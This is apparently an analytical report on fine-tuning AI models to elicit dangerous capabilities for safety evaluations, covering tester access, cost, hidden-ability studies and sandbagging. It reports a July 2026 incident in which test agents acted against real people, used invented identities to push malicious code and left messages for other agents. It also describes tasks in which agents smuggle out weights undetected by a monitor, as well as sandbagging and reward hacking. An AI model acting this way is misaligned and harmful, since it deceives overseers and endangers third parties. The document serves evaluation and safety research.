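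- tools such as a command line or internet access
- generating several answers and choosing the best
- agent scaffolds
- groups of model instances that criticize or debate one another

None of these changes the model's parameters. AISI offers them as examples, so leaving out fine-tuning doesn't rule it out. Parts of the protocol would apply to fine-tuning unchanged. It asks researchers to establish a proper baseline, run a pilot study, keep test material out of the training data, and account for differences between the training and test data. It also requires them to report negative results, which matters because a failed training attempt can easily go unrecorded, leaving the next team to repeat it.

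AISI also uses elicitation to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and available computing power. The same approach would help with training. A tester could report separate scores for a user who can only write prompts, a customer of a fine-tuning service, and an attacker with the weights and a large budget, instead of a single number for the model's ability.

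According to AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, its Capabilities Post-Training team experiments with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on open and proprietary models, in some cases through privileged access to companies' fine-tuning services. This is evidence against the claim that outside testers can't get the access they need, though the agenda does not name the companies or models.

AISI wants this work to establish how well models can really perform in the areas that matter most for safety, including autonomous systems. It is concerned that without fuller demonstrations, governments and developers will underestimate what leading models can do and how soon those abilities will become widely available. At the time of the agenda, AISI's agent had the best result on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and ranked third among general-purpose agents on SWE-bench Verified. AISI does not separate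 the effect of training from the effects of prompts, tools and scaffolds, so these rankings can't be used to estimate an elicitation gap.

The agenda also describes a benchmark of 50 self-replication tasks, which often use simulated websites and networks. In one task, the agent has to smuggle out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without another language model detecting it. The benchmark would be a natural place to use agentic fine-tuning, but AISI does not state in the agenda whether it has run the benchmark on a model it had trained. It says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods because the work is sensitive. Anyone who relies on an AISI self-replication score should therefore ask which version of the model produced it.

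AISI's automated cybersecurity tests are quick but often miss the upper limit of a model's capabilities, so teams of cyber and AI specialists also work with the model directly to see how much they can get out of it. AISI plans to use post-training techniques to measure this limit without expert probing. Because experts may supply insight that the model lacks, their probing shows what a skilled attacker and the model can do together. Testing a fine-tuned agent on its own would instead show what an attacker could automate, which is what matters for self-replication.

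AISI treats sandbagging mainly as something to detect. It is investigating how to monitor a model's reasoning, test its answers for lies and look for signs of deception in its internal activity. Testers could combine these methods with the training that Redwood Research proposes. In one type of sandbagging on AISI's list, a model misbehaves only if it sees evidence that the date is later than its pre-release tests. Detection would be especially useful against this type because the training tasks may contain no such evidence.

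### The gap between AISI's aims and its tests

One aim of the agenda is to find the true limit of open-weight models, which AISI notes are easier to customize through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But when AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on cybersecurity in July 2026, it did no elicitation specific to either model. This was reasonable because AISI wanted to know how far open models trailed closed ones, and treating every model alike makes that comparison easier to interpret.

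However, attackers can retrain the open models freely and the closed ones only as far as their developers permit, so treating both the same way in the test does not reflect real conditions. Comparing closed models as supplied with open models after fine-tuning would give a fairer estimate of defenders' lead.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their closed models and relies on their goodwill. Its privileged fine-tuning access presumably depends on goodwill too. A company that dislikes the results could withdraw that access and still let AISI test the finished product, and the public might not notice.

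Safety during testing is another constraint. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in a cyber evaluation had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. On October 1, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation work, after tightening control of internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs the tests. Reinforcement learning needs many more runs than an ordinary evaluation, and the agent tries a wide range of behavior early in training, so an institute that trains agents in environments like these will need controls at least as strong.

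### Other testers

CAISI could also have trained GLM-5.2, since the weights were public, but it chose to test the model as released. As with AISI's July tests, no developer restriction required this. A standard procedure lets CAISI compare many models quickly.

Apollo Research specializes in testing models for deception. One of Anthropic's system cards places Apollo's external testing in the part on alignment, next to sections on sabotage and on agents that exceed their instructions. These tests examine what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Agentic fine-tuning could change those tendencies, so a tester who fine-tuned the model first would no longer be testing the model that the developer plans to release. To find out whether a dangerous tendency would matter in practice, the tester could fine-tune a separate copy and measure how well it could act on that tendency.

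Companies still do most evaluation themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. The card has sections on AISI's tests of cybersecurity and alignment, but none on outside testing of AI research ability. Unless the card says otherwise, its results come from the final model with safeguards on, so readers have to check test by test whether Anthropic used the helpful-only version.

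In the same card, Anthropic says that it did not train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks and that any skill in them probably comes from general improvement. This is an unusually direct clue about where fine-tuning might help, because Du and colleagues' results with machine-learning competitions suggest that training in a specific field can still add a lot to a model that is already a good general agent. Few developers say which dangerous fields their training has covered. If developers disclosed this for self-replication and AI research, testers could tell much more easily whether fine-tuning was likely to reveal anything.

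Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as outside evaluators, and in October it was in early talks with others, including the AI company Hugging Face. More evaluators will lead to more fine-tuning only if their agreements give them permission to train the models, enough computing power, and time to use it.

### When an evaluation does not mention fine-tuning

If a tester does not mention fine-tuning, the terms of access often suggest whether any was done. A tester with only an ordinary API could not have fine-tuned the model. If the tester had the weights or a fine-tuning service, they may have decided against fine-tuning, or may have tried it and left out a disappointing result.

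Confidentiality can also hide the answer. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. METR says this review was for confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The October assessment at Anthropic was better in this respect. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but METR had the right to say so, so readers at least know that evidence is missing.

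Testers could remove most of the doubt by stating whether they asked for training access, whether they got it and what they did with it. A tester may not fine-tune a model because the developer refused access or because the tester chose not to, and these call for different remedies. In the table, "no" means the tester did not fine-tune the model, while the other entries show how much can be learned from the published information.

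| Tester and work | Published advice on elicitation | Access | Elicitation used | Fine-tuning reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-4 experiment, 2024 | At least basic fine-tuning for agency | OpenAI's fine-tuning service | Prompts, tools, scaffold and a trained judge of actions | Only of the judge, not of the model that acted |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | As above | API to final and "railfree" versions, raw reasoning, guide to Codex | METR's usual scaffold on software tasks | Not mentioned, and the listed access would not have allowed it |
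| METR, Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | As above | API for ten business days | Runs on five tasks | Unclear, but an ordinary API would not have allowed it |
| AISI, post-training research | Prompts, tools, repeated sampling, scaffolds, groups of agents | Open weights, and privileged fine-tuning access to some proprietary models | All of these, plus fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes, but the agenda links no autonomy score to it |
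| AISI, open-weight cyber tests, July 2026 | As above | Public weights | Nothing specific to the model | No |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, July 2026 | – | Public weights | Standard scaffold, refusals left in place | No |

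## Carrying out the fine-tuning: access, data, training and cost

A tester who wants to fine-tune a model first has to get permission to train it, because access limits every later choice. The tester then builds tasks, collects trajectories, trains the model, and repeats the original test.

### Four forms of access

The simplest form of access is a public fine-tuning service. The tester only has to upload trajectories for supervised fine-tuning, or supply a grader instead for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a service in which a program written by the customer scores each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This suits tasks with a short final answer. Microsoft (2026), which has offered the same kind of training on its own cloud, gives an example of a grader that only compares strings. An autonomy task ends with something like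 a working server, so the tester needs to find out whether the service can run the agent's tools during training. The tester also cannot see the weights or the training code, and the service's data screening may reject some trajectories.

A developer can lift some of these limits by giving a chosen tester privileged access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes unfiltered fine-tuning on the tester's own data as "grey-box" access, halfway between querying a model and inspecting all of it. It reserves the choice of loss function for the deepest level, "white-box" access. A tester fine-tuning an agent may need that choice to exclude a faulty command from the loss while still training on the recovery from it, or to reward separate decisions within a run, as Du and colleagues did to get their gain from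 reinforcement learning. Without white-box access, the tester can do these things only if the service supports them.

The developer can also run the training itself on the tester's data. The tester then benefits from the developer's software and engineers, and the weights stay with the developer. But the tester can't see how hard the engineers tried, so if the model doesn't improve, the tester can't tell whether the training was careless or the model had nothing left to gain. The tester should ask for the training curves, the intermediate versions of the model and a list of the settings tried. The tester should also keep the test tasks private so that the developer can't train on them.

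A tester who holds a model's weights can use any fine-tuning method and can see everything about the model except how the developer made it, but has to supply the hardware and expertise. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators testing a closed model with white-box access.

### Why developers refuse

Security is the most serious reason for limiting evaluators' access to fine-tuning. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rated the risks of different kinds of evaluator access after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They rated permission to change a model's parameters, which includes fine-tuning, as the riskiest, with high risks of tampering with the model, bypassing its safeguards, using it to cause harm, and keeping access after the test should have ended.

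That rating probably overstates the danger of a fine-tuning service. Hurel and colleagues put fine-tuning in the same row as direct editing of the weights, and part of their concern is that a change would affect everyone who later uses the model. But a tester who trains a private copy changes nothing for other users. The copy can still be dangerous, and screening the training data is not enough to prevent that. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an automated auditor that caught 56% of harmful training jobs at a 1% false-alarm rate. Those jobs used attacks that ordinary content filters had missed.

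Trade secrets are another reason. Fine-tuning access often comes with other information, such as the probabilities a model gives to each token, that outsiders can use to work out details of its architecture. An evaluator who works for several companies could also accidentally carry know-how from one to another.

Giving testers fine-tuning access also takes staff time, because someone at the company has to set it up and supervise it, often in the busiest weeks before a launch. The EU Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Over a longer period, the developer may keep changing the model, and the tester could finish training a version that the company no longer plans to release.

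Charnock and colleagues conclude that grey-box access, including fine-tuning, is clearly feasible for leading companies today. They cite a precedent from 2023, when OpenAI offered supervised fine-tuning on custom data. The high risk rating from Hurel and colleagues does not necessarily contradict this, because it describes the access before any protections. They go on to recommend protections, including isolated environments for fine-tuning and credentials that expire automatically. With those in place, security is a weak reason to refuse a vetted tester, and weaker still if the company sells fine-tuning of the same model to its customers. The AI Evaluator Forum recommends that testers get fine-tuning access whenever users have it.

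### What outsiders can train in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start as of May 7, 2026. In July, OpenAI also cut off organizations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and the remaining customers cannot create new training jobs from January 6, 2027. OpenAI also set October 23 as the shutdown date for o4-mini, the reasoning model that Microsoft was still offering for reinforcement fine-tuning in April. A tester who wants to repeat METR's 2024 work on a current OpenAI model would therefore need a private arrangement with the company.

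Google, by contrast, is expanding access to fine-tuning, but only for its smaller models. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record that supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on November 20. The entries for the stronger Gemini 4 models released that month do not mention fine-tuning. Public fine-tuning of Anthropic's models is available through Amazon's cloud business, AWS, whose *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024.

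Open-weight models are much easier to train. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) announces support for gpt-oss-120b and several Qwen and DeepSeek models in a service that offers supervised and reinforcement training and manages the hardware. The 12 additions do not include GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so a tester who wants to know the worst case for the strongest open models will probably have to rent and manage a cluster.

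An outside tester can fine-tune a strong open-weight model or a weaker closed one, but has to negotiate with the developer to fine-tune a leading closed model.

### Preparing tasks and trajectories

Before collecting any data, the tester divides the tasks into training tasks, a validation set for deciding when to stop training, and held-out tasks for the final score. Each family of related tasks should stay in one group, because two versions of the same server task share most of their solution. Individual tasks can also appear in more than one set, so Wallace and colleagues, who used Cybench as their validation set, dropped a few of its challenges that overlapped with their other sets.

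For self-replication, each group should contain tasks from all four of AISI's stages, from obtaining weights to persisting on a new machine. Training on three stages and testing on the fourth would understate the risk, because an attacker would train on all four.

Testers can use failed runs to decide what to train. METR separates failures with a simple general fix, such as stopping to wait for a human's approval, from real limits, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical concept. It calls a third group trade-offs, because fixing them in one task can cause problems in another. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but training it to hurry could make it careless on other tasks. METR recommends fixing every major type of failure on the development tasks. If new types keep appearing, testers can stop after fixing the five most important.

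The tester then runs the model many times on the training tasks, using the scaffold of the final test. Wallace and colleagues kept gpt-oss at its highest reasoning setting in both training and testing, which is sensible when the aim is to find the model's limit. An automatic check removes the failed runs. Some successful runs also need removing, because an agent that finds the expected answer in a hidden file will pass the check, and training on that run teaches the model to cheat. Someone should read a sample of the successful runs to catch such cases.

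Easy tasks produce most of the successes, so the tester should limit how many come from each task. That makes the collection more expensive. To get $k$ successes from every task, where the model succeeds on task $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected number of attempts is

$$\sum_i \frac{k}{p_i}$$

Collecting ten successes on each of 200 tasks takes 8,000 attempts if the model succeeds 25% of the time on every task. If it succeeds 45% of the time on half of the tasks and 5% of the time on the other half, its average success rate is still 25%, but it needs about 22,000 attempts, 20,000 of them on the harder half.

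Some developers of closed models show users only a summary of the model's reasoning. Trajectories from such a model lack the text that led to each command, and training on them may teach the model to act without thinking first. Testers negotiating for training access should also ask for the raw reasoning.

### Training, stopping and retesting

Supervised fine-tuning is cheaper and is the natural place to start, because reinforcement learning needs batches of attempts that mix successes and failures. With eight attempts per task and a success rate of $p$, the chance of a mixed batch is

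$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

This is 90% at a success rate of 25%, but only 15% at a rate of 2%. A tester can therefore use supervised fine-tuning to raise the success rate before switching to reinforcement learning, as Du and colleagues did. If only supervised fine-tuning is available, as with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the tester can't tell from a disappointing result how much reinforcement learning would have added.

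During training, the tester saves the model at intervals, runs each saved version on the validation set and keeps the best. Small validation sets make this choice unreliable. With 50 tasks, one attempt at each and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. If ten saved versions were equally good and the measurements were independent, the best would look about 11 points better than it was. The reported result should therefore come from the held-out tasks rather than the validation set, and the tester should run the held-out tasks only after choosing a version.

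The retest uses the same scaffold, time limit, token budget and number of attempts for the original and trained models. Training may lengthen the runs by making the agent work more thoroughly. If the trained agent then hits the token limit, the comparison will understate the gain, so the test is worth repeating with a larger token budget for both models.

METR recommends using whichever version of the model performs best. If training made the model worse, the original score is the better estimate of its capabilities. METR also warns against choosing which runs to exclude or repeat in a way that lowers the total score, and treats a significantly lower score afterwards as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation.

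### Signs that the training went wrong

When a model overfits, its success on the training tasks keeps rising while its validation score stalls or falls. According to METR, a less obvious sign is that the model fails in different ways on the development and test tasks. If it has stopped abandoning training tasks early but still abandons the held-out ones, it has probably learned the training tasks themselves rather than a general habit of persisting. Using an earlier saved version of the model or training on more varied tasks may help.

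Training on another model's runs can damage a model's own reasoning. Those runs may depend on knowledge the model lacks, so it learns to copy the other model's style without being able to do the work. The tester may see shorter reasoning, confident mistakes and a lower score than before training. A test unrelated to the training helps to detect this damage. Wallace and colleagues used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to check that training gpt-oss not to refuse had preserved its other abilities. If another model's runs do harm, the safest remedy is to return to training on the model's own successful runs. The tester can also reword the other model's runs in the trained model's style, though this did not help gpt-oss.

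Broken tool formats are easier to spot, because the tester can count the commands that the scaffold fails to read before and after training. Zhou and colleagues saw valid submissions drop sharply in a different scaffold after imitation training, but this drop is weak evidence of the model's ability to do machine learning. METR classes simple formatting errors as trivial problems, so the tester can repair the run and let it continue. More generally, failure on many easy tasks suggests that the problem lies in the setup or the training.

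To catch a model that has learned to fool the check during reinforcement learning, the tester should read the highest-scoring runs first.

### What it costs

Suppose the tester wants 2,000 successful trajectories of 60,000 tokens each, or 120 million training tokens. At a 25% success rate, collecting them takes 8,000 attempts. The model is gpt-oss-120b, which uses about 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so one pass through the data requires

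$$6 \times (5.1 \times 10^9) \times (1.2 \times 10^8) \approx 3.7 \times 10^{18}$$

operations. An NVIDIA H100 can do about $10^{15}$ a second. If it achieves 40% of that, one pass takes two and a half hours, and at an assumed $2 an hour it costs about $5. The formula leaves out part of the work of handling long contexts, but even ten times the cost would be small.

Memory is a bigger obstacle. Updating all 117 billion parameters takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 1.9 terabytes in total, which requires 24 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Methods that train only a small set of added parameters need far fewer GPUs.

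The rest of the project costs much more than the training pass. The table below assumes that staff time costs $100 an hour and that each attempt takes an hour on a machine costing $2 an hour, because the server task and most machine-learning tasks need a graphics card. For reinforcement learning, it assumes 100 updates, each using eight attempts at each of 64 tasks.

| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
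| Writing tasks and automatic checks | 200 tasks, 10 staff hours each | $200,000 |
| Attempts for supervised fine-tuning | 8,000 machine-hours | $16,000 |
| Reading a tenth of the successes | 200 runs, half an hour each | $10,000 |
| Supervised training | Three passes with each of ten settings, 77 card-hours | $150 |
| Attempts for reinforcement learning | 51,200 machine-hours | $102,000 |

Running the model during the attempts adds less than $1,000 if each card writes 1,000 tokens a second. The tasks are the largest expense, so a tester who already has a suitable set, or can generate one automatically as Zhou and colleagues did, saves most of the money. The attempts are the next largest expense. If success is as uneven as in the earlier example, the tester needs 22,000 attempts instead of 8,000, and they cost $44,000.

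The compute for training a frontier model is still cheap. With an assumed 100 billion active parameters, one pass over the training data takes about 50 card-hours, or $100. But an outside tester pays the developer's prices per token, and an agent rereads its growing context at every step, so a 60,000-token run with 40 steps reads about 1.2 million tokens. If the model writes 20,000 of the 60,000 tokens, and the developer charges $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, each run costs $6.50. These are round figures for illustration, and a tester should substitute the developer's current prices.

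Caching, which stores the context between steps, greatly reduces the cost. From January 12, 2027, Google Cloud will charge 1.25 times the normal input price to store context for its newest Gemini 4 models. If reading it back costs a tenth of the normal price, an attempt costs about $1.45. The 8,000 attempts would then cost about $12,000 in tokens, and the 51,200 attempts for reinforcement learning about $74,000. A service that charged $25 per million training tokens would add $9,000 for three passes. Including the tasks, machines and reading, supervised fine-tuning costs about $250,000 and reinforcement learning another $176,000. Together they stay within the seven-figure computing budget that OpenAI assumed for an attacker.

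Time is a tighter constraint than money. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, which is 336 hours if the machines also run on nights and weekends. On 200 machines, 8,000 one-hour attempts take 40 hours. Four people can read the sample in about three working days, and training and retesting take a few more. Supervised fine-tuning therefore fits within the access period if the tester builds the tasks and checks beforehand and the developer allows 200 runs at once.

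Reinforcement learning is slower because each update normally can't begin until its attempts finish. With one-hour tasks, 100 updates take at least 100 hours, however many machines the tester rents. With the eight-hour tasks common in AI research assessments, they take at least 800 hours, or 33 days, which is longer than even the EU Code's 20 business days. The tester can save time by starting new attempts before the last update is complete, which makes training somewhat less stable, or by using smaller datasets to shorten the tasks.

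The short period also rules out some savings. Google Cloud charges half price for model calls that can wait, and aims to complete each one within 24 hours. An agent makes its calls one after another, so a 40-step run could take up to 40 days.

A tester can save time by first rehearsing the whole procedure on an open-weight model. The rehearsal exposes faulty checks and broken formats before the ten days begin. It also gives a realistic estimate of the success rate, which the tester needs to decide how many attempts to make.

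## Telling revealed ability from taught ability, and handling the trained model

Suppose the training raises the model's score on held-out replication tasks from 20% to 50%. The extra 30 points could be ability the model already had but seldom used, or ability it learned from the training. The tester has to find out which, because the two support different conclusions. The tester also has to keep the trained model from doing harm, since it is more dangerous than the one the developer supplied.

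### The objection that training teaches the test

Enough training would raise a model's score on almost any test. A mediocre model trained on ten thousand recorded server installations would probably learn to install servers. The small model that beat much larger ones on Kaggle tasks had trained on those same tasks. If every model passes after training, the assessment has mostly measured the training data and can't distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

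Taught ability matters too, because an attacker can also train the model. Someone who steals weights to build a self-replicating agent doesn't care whether the model already had the ability. If teaching it costs $50,000, anyone with the weights and that much money can build the agent.

Each side is right about different claims. Suppose an assessment claims that customers who can only prompt the model cannot get it to replicate, or that the model would not replicate unprompted. Ability the model already had counts against either claim, because an untried prompt might bring it out or the model might be holding it back, but ability that only further training could add does not. If the claim covers people who can train the model, taught ability also counts, up to what they can afford to teach it. For a claim about marginal risk, taught ability counts only if attackers could not teach the same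 thing equally well to a model they already have.

The boundary between the two kinds of ability is blurred. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) counts a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that does not itself supply the ability. Under this definition, a prompt may ask the model to translate like a professional but may not include a French–English dictionary. But a real user can paste in the dictionary, or a long manual on running servers, so testers concerned about misuse should assume that every user can teach the model whatever fits in a prompt.

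### Experiments with deliberately hidden ability

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues tested fine-tuning on password-locked models, which METR suggests using to try out an elicitation procedure. The models, mostly with about 7 billion parameters, imitated a much weaker model unless the prompt contained the password. The team tried to restore the good answers by fine-tuning without the password, then compared the results with each model's score when it had the password.

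In tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the ability. Multiple-choice exam questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Training on one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others.

In one check, training the locked models on the weak model's answers still raised scores slightly on two of the four tasks. Those answers were no better than the ones the locked models already gave, so the gain is hard to explain as teaching.

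Recovery was incomplete when the demonstrations were poor. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, an early and fairly weak model, scored below the password level no matter how many answers they were trained on. On a task that involved explaining errors in code, even good demonstrations did not fully recover the ability, probably because the model could not imitate them well. Reinforcement learning usually recovered most of the ability in coding but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward because it imitated such a weak model. In a toy experiment, unlocking models that had learned to hide an ability from the start of their training took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that learned to hide it later.

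These were small models answering single questions without tools, so the numbers of demonstrations do not carry over to agents that work for hours. A password is also a simple switch, so abilities hidden for other reasons may be harder to recover.

Later experiments used larger models and tougher conditions. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study by AISI, the research organization FAR.AI and Anthropic, one team built five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless they received a password. A second team had to identify those two. Fine-tuning either model on a single correct demonstration of a test restored its full performance on that test. Training the models not to refuse did not restore any of the lost performance, so testing a helpful-only version is not a reliable way to uncover hidden ability.

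Training was less useful for proving that a model had been hiding ability, because the harmless models sometimes improved too. One gained 10 points on a set of science questions. Even with training allowed, the second team classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train on the tested tasks to remove any hidden underperformance, since that is easier than detecting it.

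A large gain can also overstate how much ability was hidden. On a set of hacking challenges, one of the underperforming models gained about 36 points after training on a single demonstration, but entering its password raised its score by only 13. The other 23 points could be hidden ability that the password did not unlock, or ability the model learned from the demonstration. Some could also be luck, because the method keeps whichever version of the model scores best on the test itself.

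Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that reinforcement learning failed to restore performance in models they had trained to resist it, including on AI research tasks, but supervised training on harmless examples quickly restored it. A tester who gets no improvement from reinforcement learning should therefore try supervised fine-tuning before concluding that the ability is missing. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models by changing their internal activity instead of training them. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a model that began to underperform without being trained to.

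### Checks on a gain

Someone assessing an ordinary model has no password, so the evidence about where a gain came from is indirect. Four checks help.

If training brought out an ability the model already had, that ability should also appear in tasks that have little in common with the training tasks. To check this, the tester trains a second copy of the model without one of AISI's four self-replication stages, such as obtaining computing power, and then tests it on that stage. A large gain there suggests that the training brought out a general ability.

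A gain that does not transfer to other tests is harder to interpret. In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, the model that underperformed on many tests improved on most of them after training on one. The model that underperformed only on the hacking challenges did not improve on them after training on other tests. So when a gain does not transfer, the training may have taught a narrow skill, or the model may still be hiding a skill that the training did not cover.

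The tester can vary the number of examples by training separate copies of the model on, for example, 20, 200 and 2,000 trajectories and plotting the scores. A jump after 20 followed by a plateau suggests that the model already had the ability, because 20 examples are usually too few to teach a broad skill. A steady climb suggests that the training taught it. The trajectories already exist and training takes little compute, so most of the extra work is in testing the copies.

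An early jump can mislead if the test is narrow. In Taylor's study, one demonstration raised most of the models to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and the model could repeat the winning moves. A server test that always presents the same error has the same weakness.

The tester can give the same training to **a weaker control model** that almost certainly lacks the ability. If the control improves as much as the stronger model, measured in log-odds, the ability probably came from the training trajectories. The control has to be good enough to use the tools, or it will fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. If the control improves much less, that is only moderate evidence that the stronger model already had the ability, since stronger models may also learn more from the same examples.

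The tester can check whether an attacker could afford the same fine-tuning. This shows whether the taught ability matters, though it does not separate taught from revealed ability. The tester should count the cost of the trajectories as well as the computing. An attacker may be unable to get trajectories from a developer's unreleased model at any price, so a fairer test would use only data the attacker could collect, buy or generate.

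### Two equal gains with different causes

In this invented example, two testers each assess a different model for self-replication. Each tester has skilled people record 2,000 runs on its own training tasks, at $400 a recording, and trains its model on them. Both models' success rates on held-out tasks rise from 20% to 50%.

| Check | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| As supplied | 20% | 20% |
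| After 20 recordings | 45% | 21% |
| After 200 recordings | 49% | 32% |
| After 2,000 recordings | 50% | 50% |
| Stage left out of the training | 20% to 46% | 20% to 24% |
| Weaker control, same 2,000 recordings | 5% to 6% | 5% to 17% |
| Cost of the recordings behind most of the gain | $8,000 | $800,000 |

Model A probably had most of the ability already. It gained 25 of its 30 points from the first 20 recordings, improved almost as much on the stage it had not trained on, and far outperformed the control. The original 20% is therefore not a safe estimate even for customers who can only prompt the model, because one of them might find a prompt that raises its score as much as those recordings did. The tester should assume that any user could reach about 45% unless there is good evidence that they can't.

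Model B seems to have learned most of the ability from the recordings, since its log-odds of success rose by 1.39, close to the control's 1.36. A 20% success rate remains a reasonable estimate for customers who can only prompt the model, but the right figure for someone with stolen weights and a seven-figure budget is 50%. A lone criminal with $10,000 could pay for only 25 recordings, which would barely raise the score.

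Releasing model B adds risk even though the control also gained from the training. After the same training, the control succeeds only 17% of the time, so an attacker who had the recordings would much rather have model B. The $800,000 cost estimate also assumes that the attacker has to make the recordings. If the tester published them, the attacker would pay only for a training run.

Real results are likely to be less clear. The machine-learning agent that Du and colleagues trained also improved on other kinds of task, as model A did, but its gains could still have come from the larger models whose runs it imitated. Training a weaker model on the same runs would help show whether they did.

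### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Training an agent only on harmless tasks can still make it more harmful. Hahm and colleagues, whose gains in web navigation and coding were described earlier, trained their models only on ordinary tasks. They also measured how often the models completed or refused harmful tasks. Each pair of figures in the table gives the rate before and after training.

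| Model | Field | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | Web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Code | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

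All five models completed more harmful tasks after training, but not always because they had become more willing. Most of Qwen's increase came from greater competence. It completed four times as many harmful web tasks as before, even though it also refused more of them. Assuming no task counts as both completed and refused, the share it neither completed nor refused fell from about 83% to 30%. Llama's increase is more clearly linked to lost refusals, since its refusal rate fell by 24 points.

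The experiment has other limits. The models were small or are now old. The web test had only 63 harmful tasks, none needing more than four steps. Its prompt also told the agents to try not to reject user requests, which may partly explain why GLM and Qwen refused so little even before training. The code tests did not use that prompt, and refusals fell in all five models there.

Refusal figures also depend on how researchers measure them. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on harmless, non-agentic tasks. The apparent loss of safety varied with the training task, the safety test and the program that judged the answers. After training on multiple-choice questions, one model answered harmful requests with single letters, and the judging program marked many of these meaningless answers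 as unsafe. Hahm and colleagues avoided this problem in their web test by checking whether the agent had carried out the harmful action.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally got worse during the first two passes through the training data and then recovered somewhat. Hahm and colleagues made only one pass, so longer training might have weakened refusals less. However, nobody has shown that this pattern holds for agents.

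In practice, assessments should use a helpful-only version of the model both before and after training. Otherwise, a model that has merely stopped refusing will appear to have gained ability.

Hahm and colleagues restored many of the agent's refusals by adding a short opening phrase to its responses, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. A company that sells tuned agents could protect its customers this way, but someone who stole the weights could run them without the phrase.

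### The July 2026 incident

Agents can do harm during a test even if nobody has trained them for the dangerous task. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

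In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

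The agents did not break out of their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, as was then standard in its cyber tests, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI does not report that anyone had fine-tuned the agents for the test, so the incident is not evidence that agentic fine-tuning makes such behavior more likely. It shows that ordinary models can already behave this way in a permissive test, so testers should not expect a model trained for self-replication to be safer.

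Fine-tuning also requires many more runs. If one run in a thousand went out of bounds, the 8,000 attempts in the earlier cost estimate would include about eight such runs, and the 51,200 attempts for reinforcement learning would include about 51. If the model can pass the automatic check by attacking an outside system, reinforcement learning would reward the attack like any other cheating.

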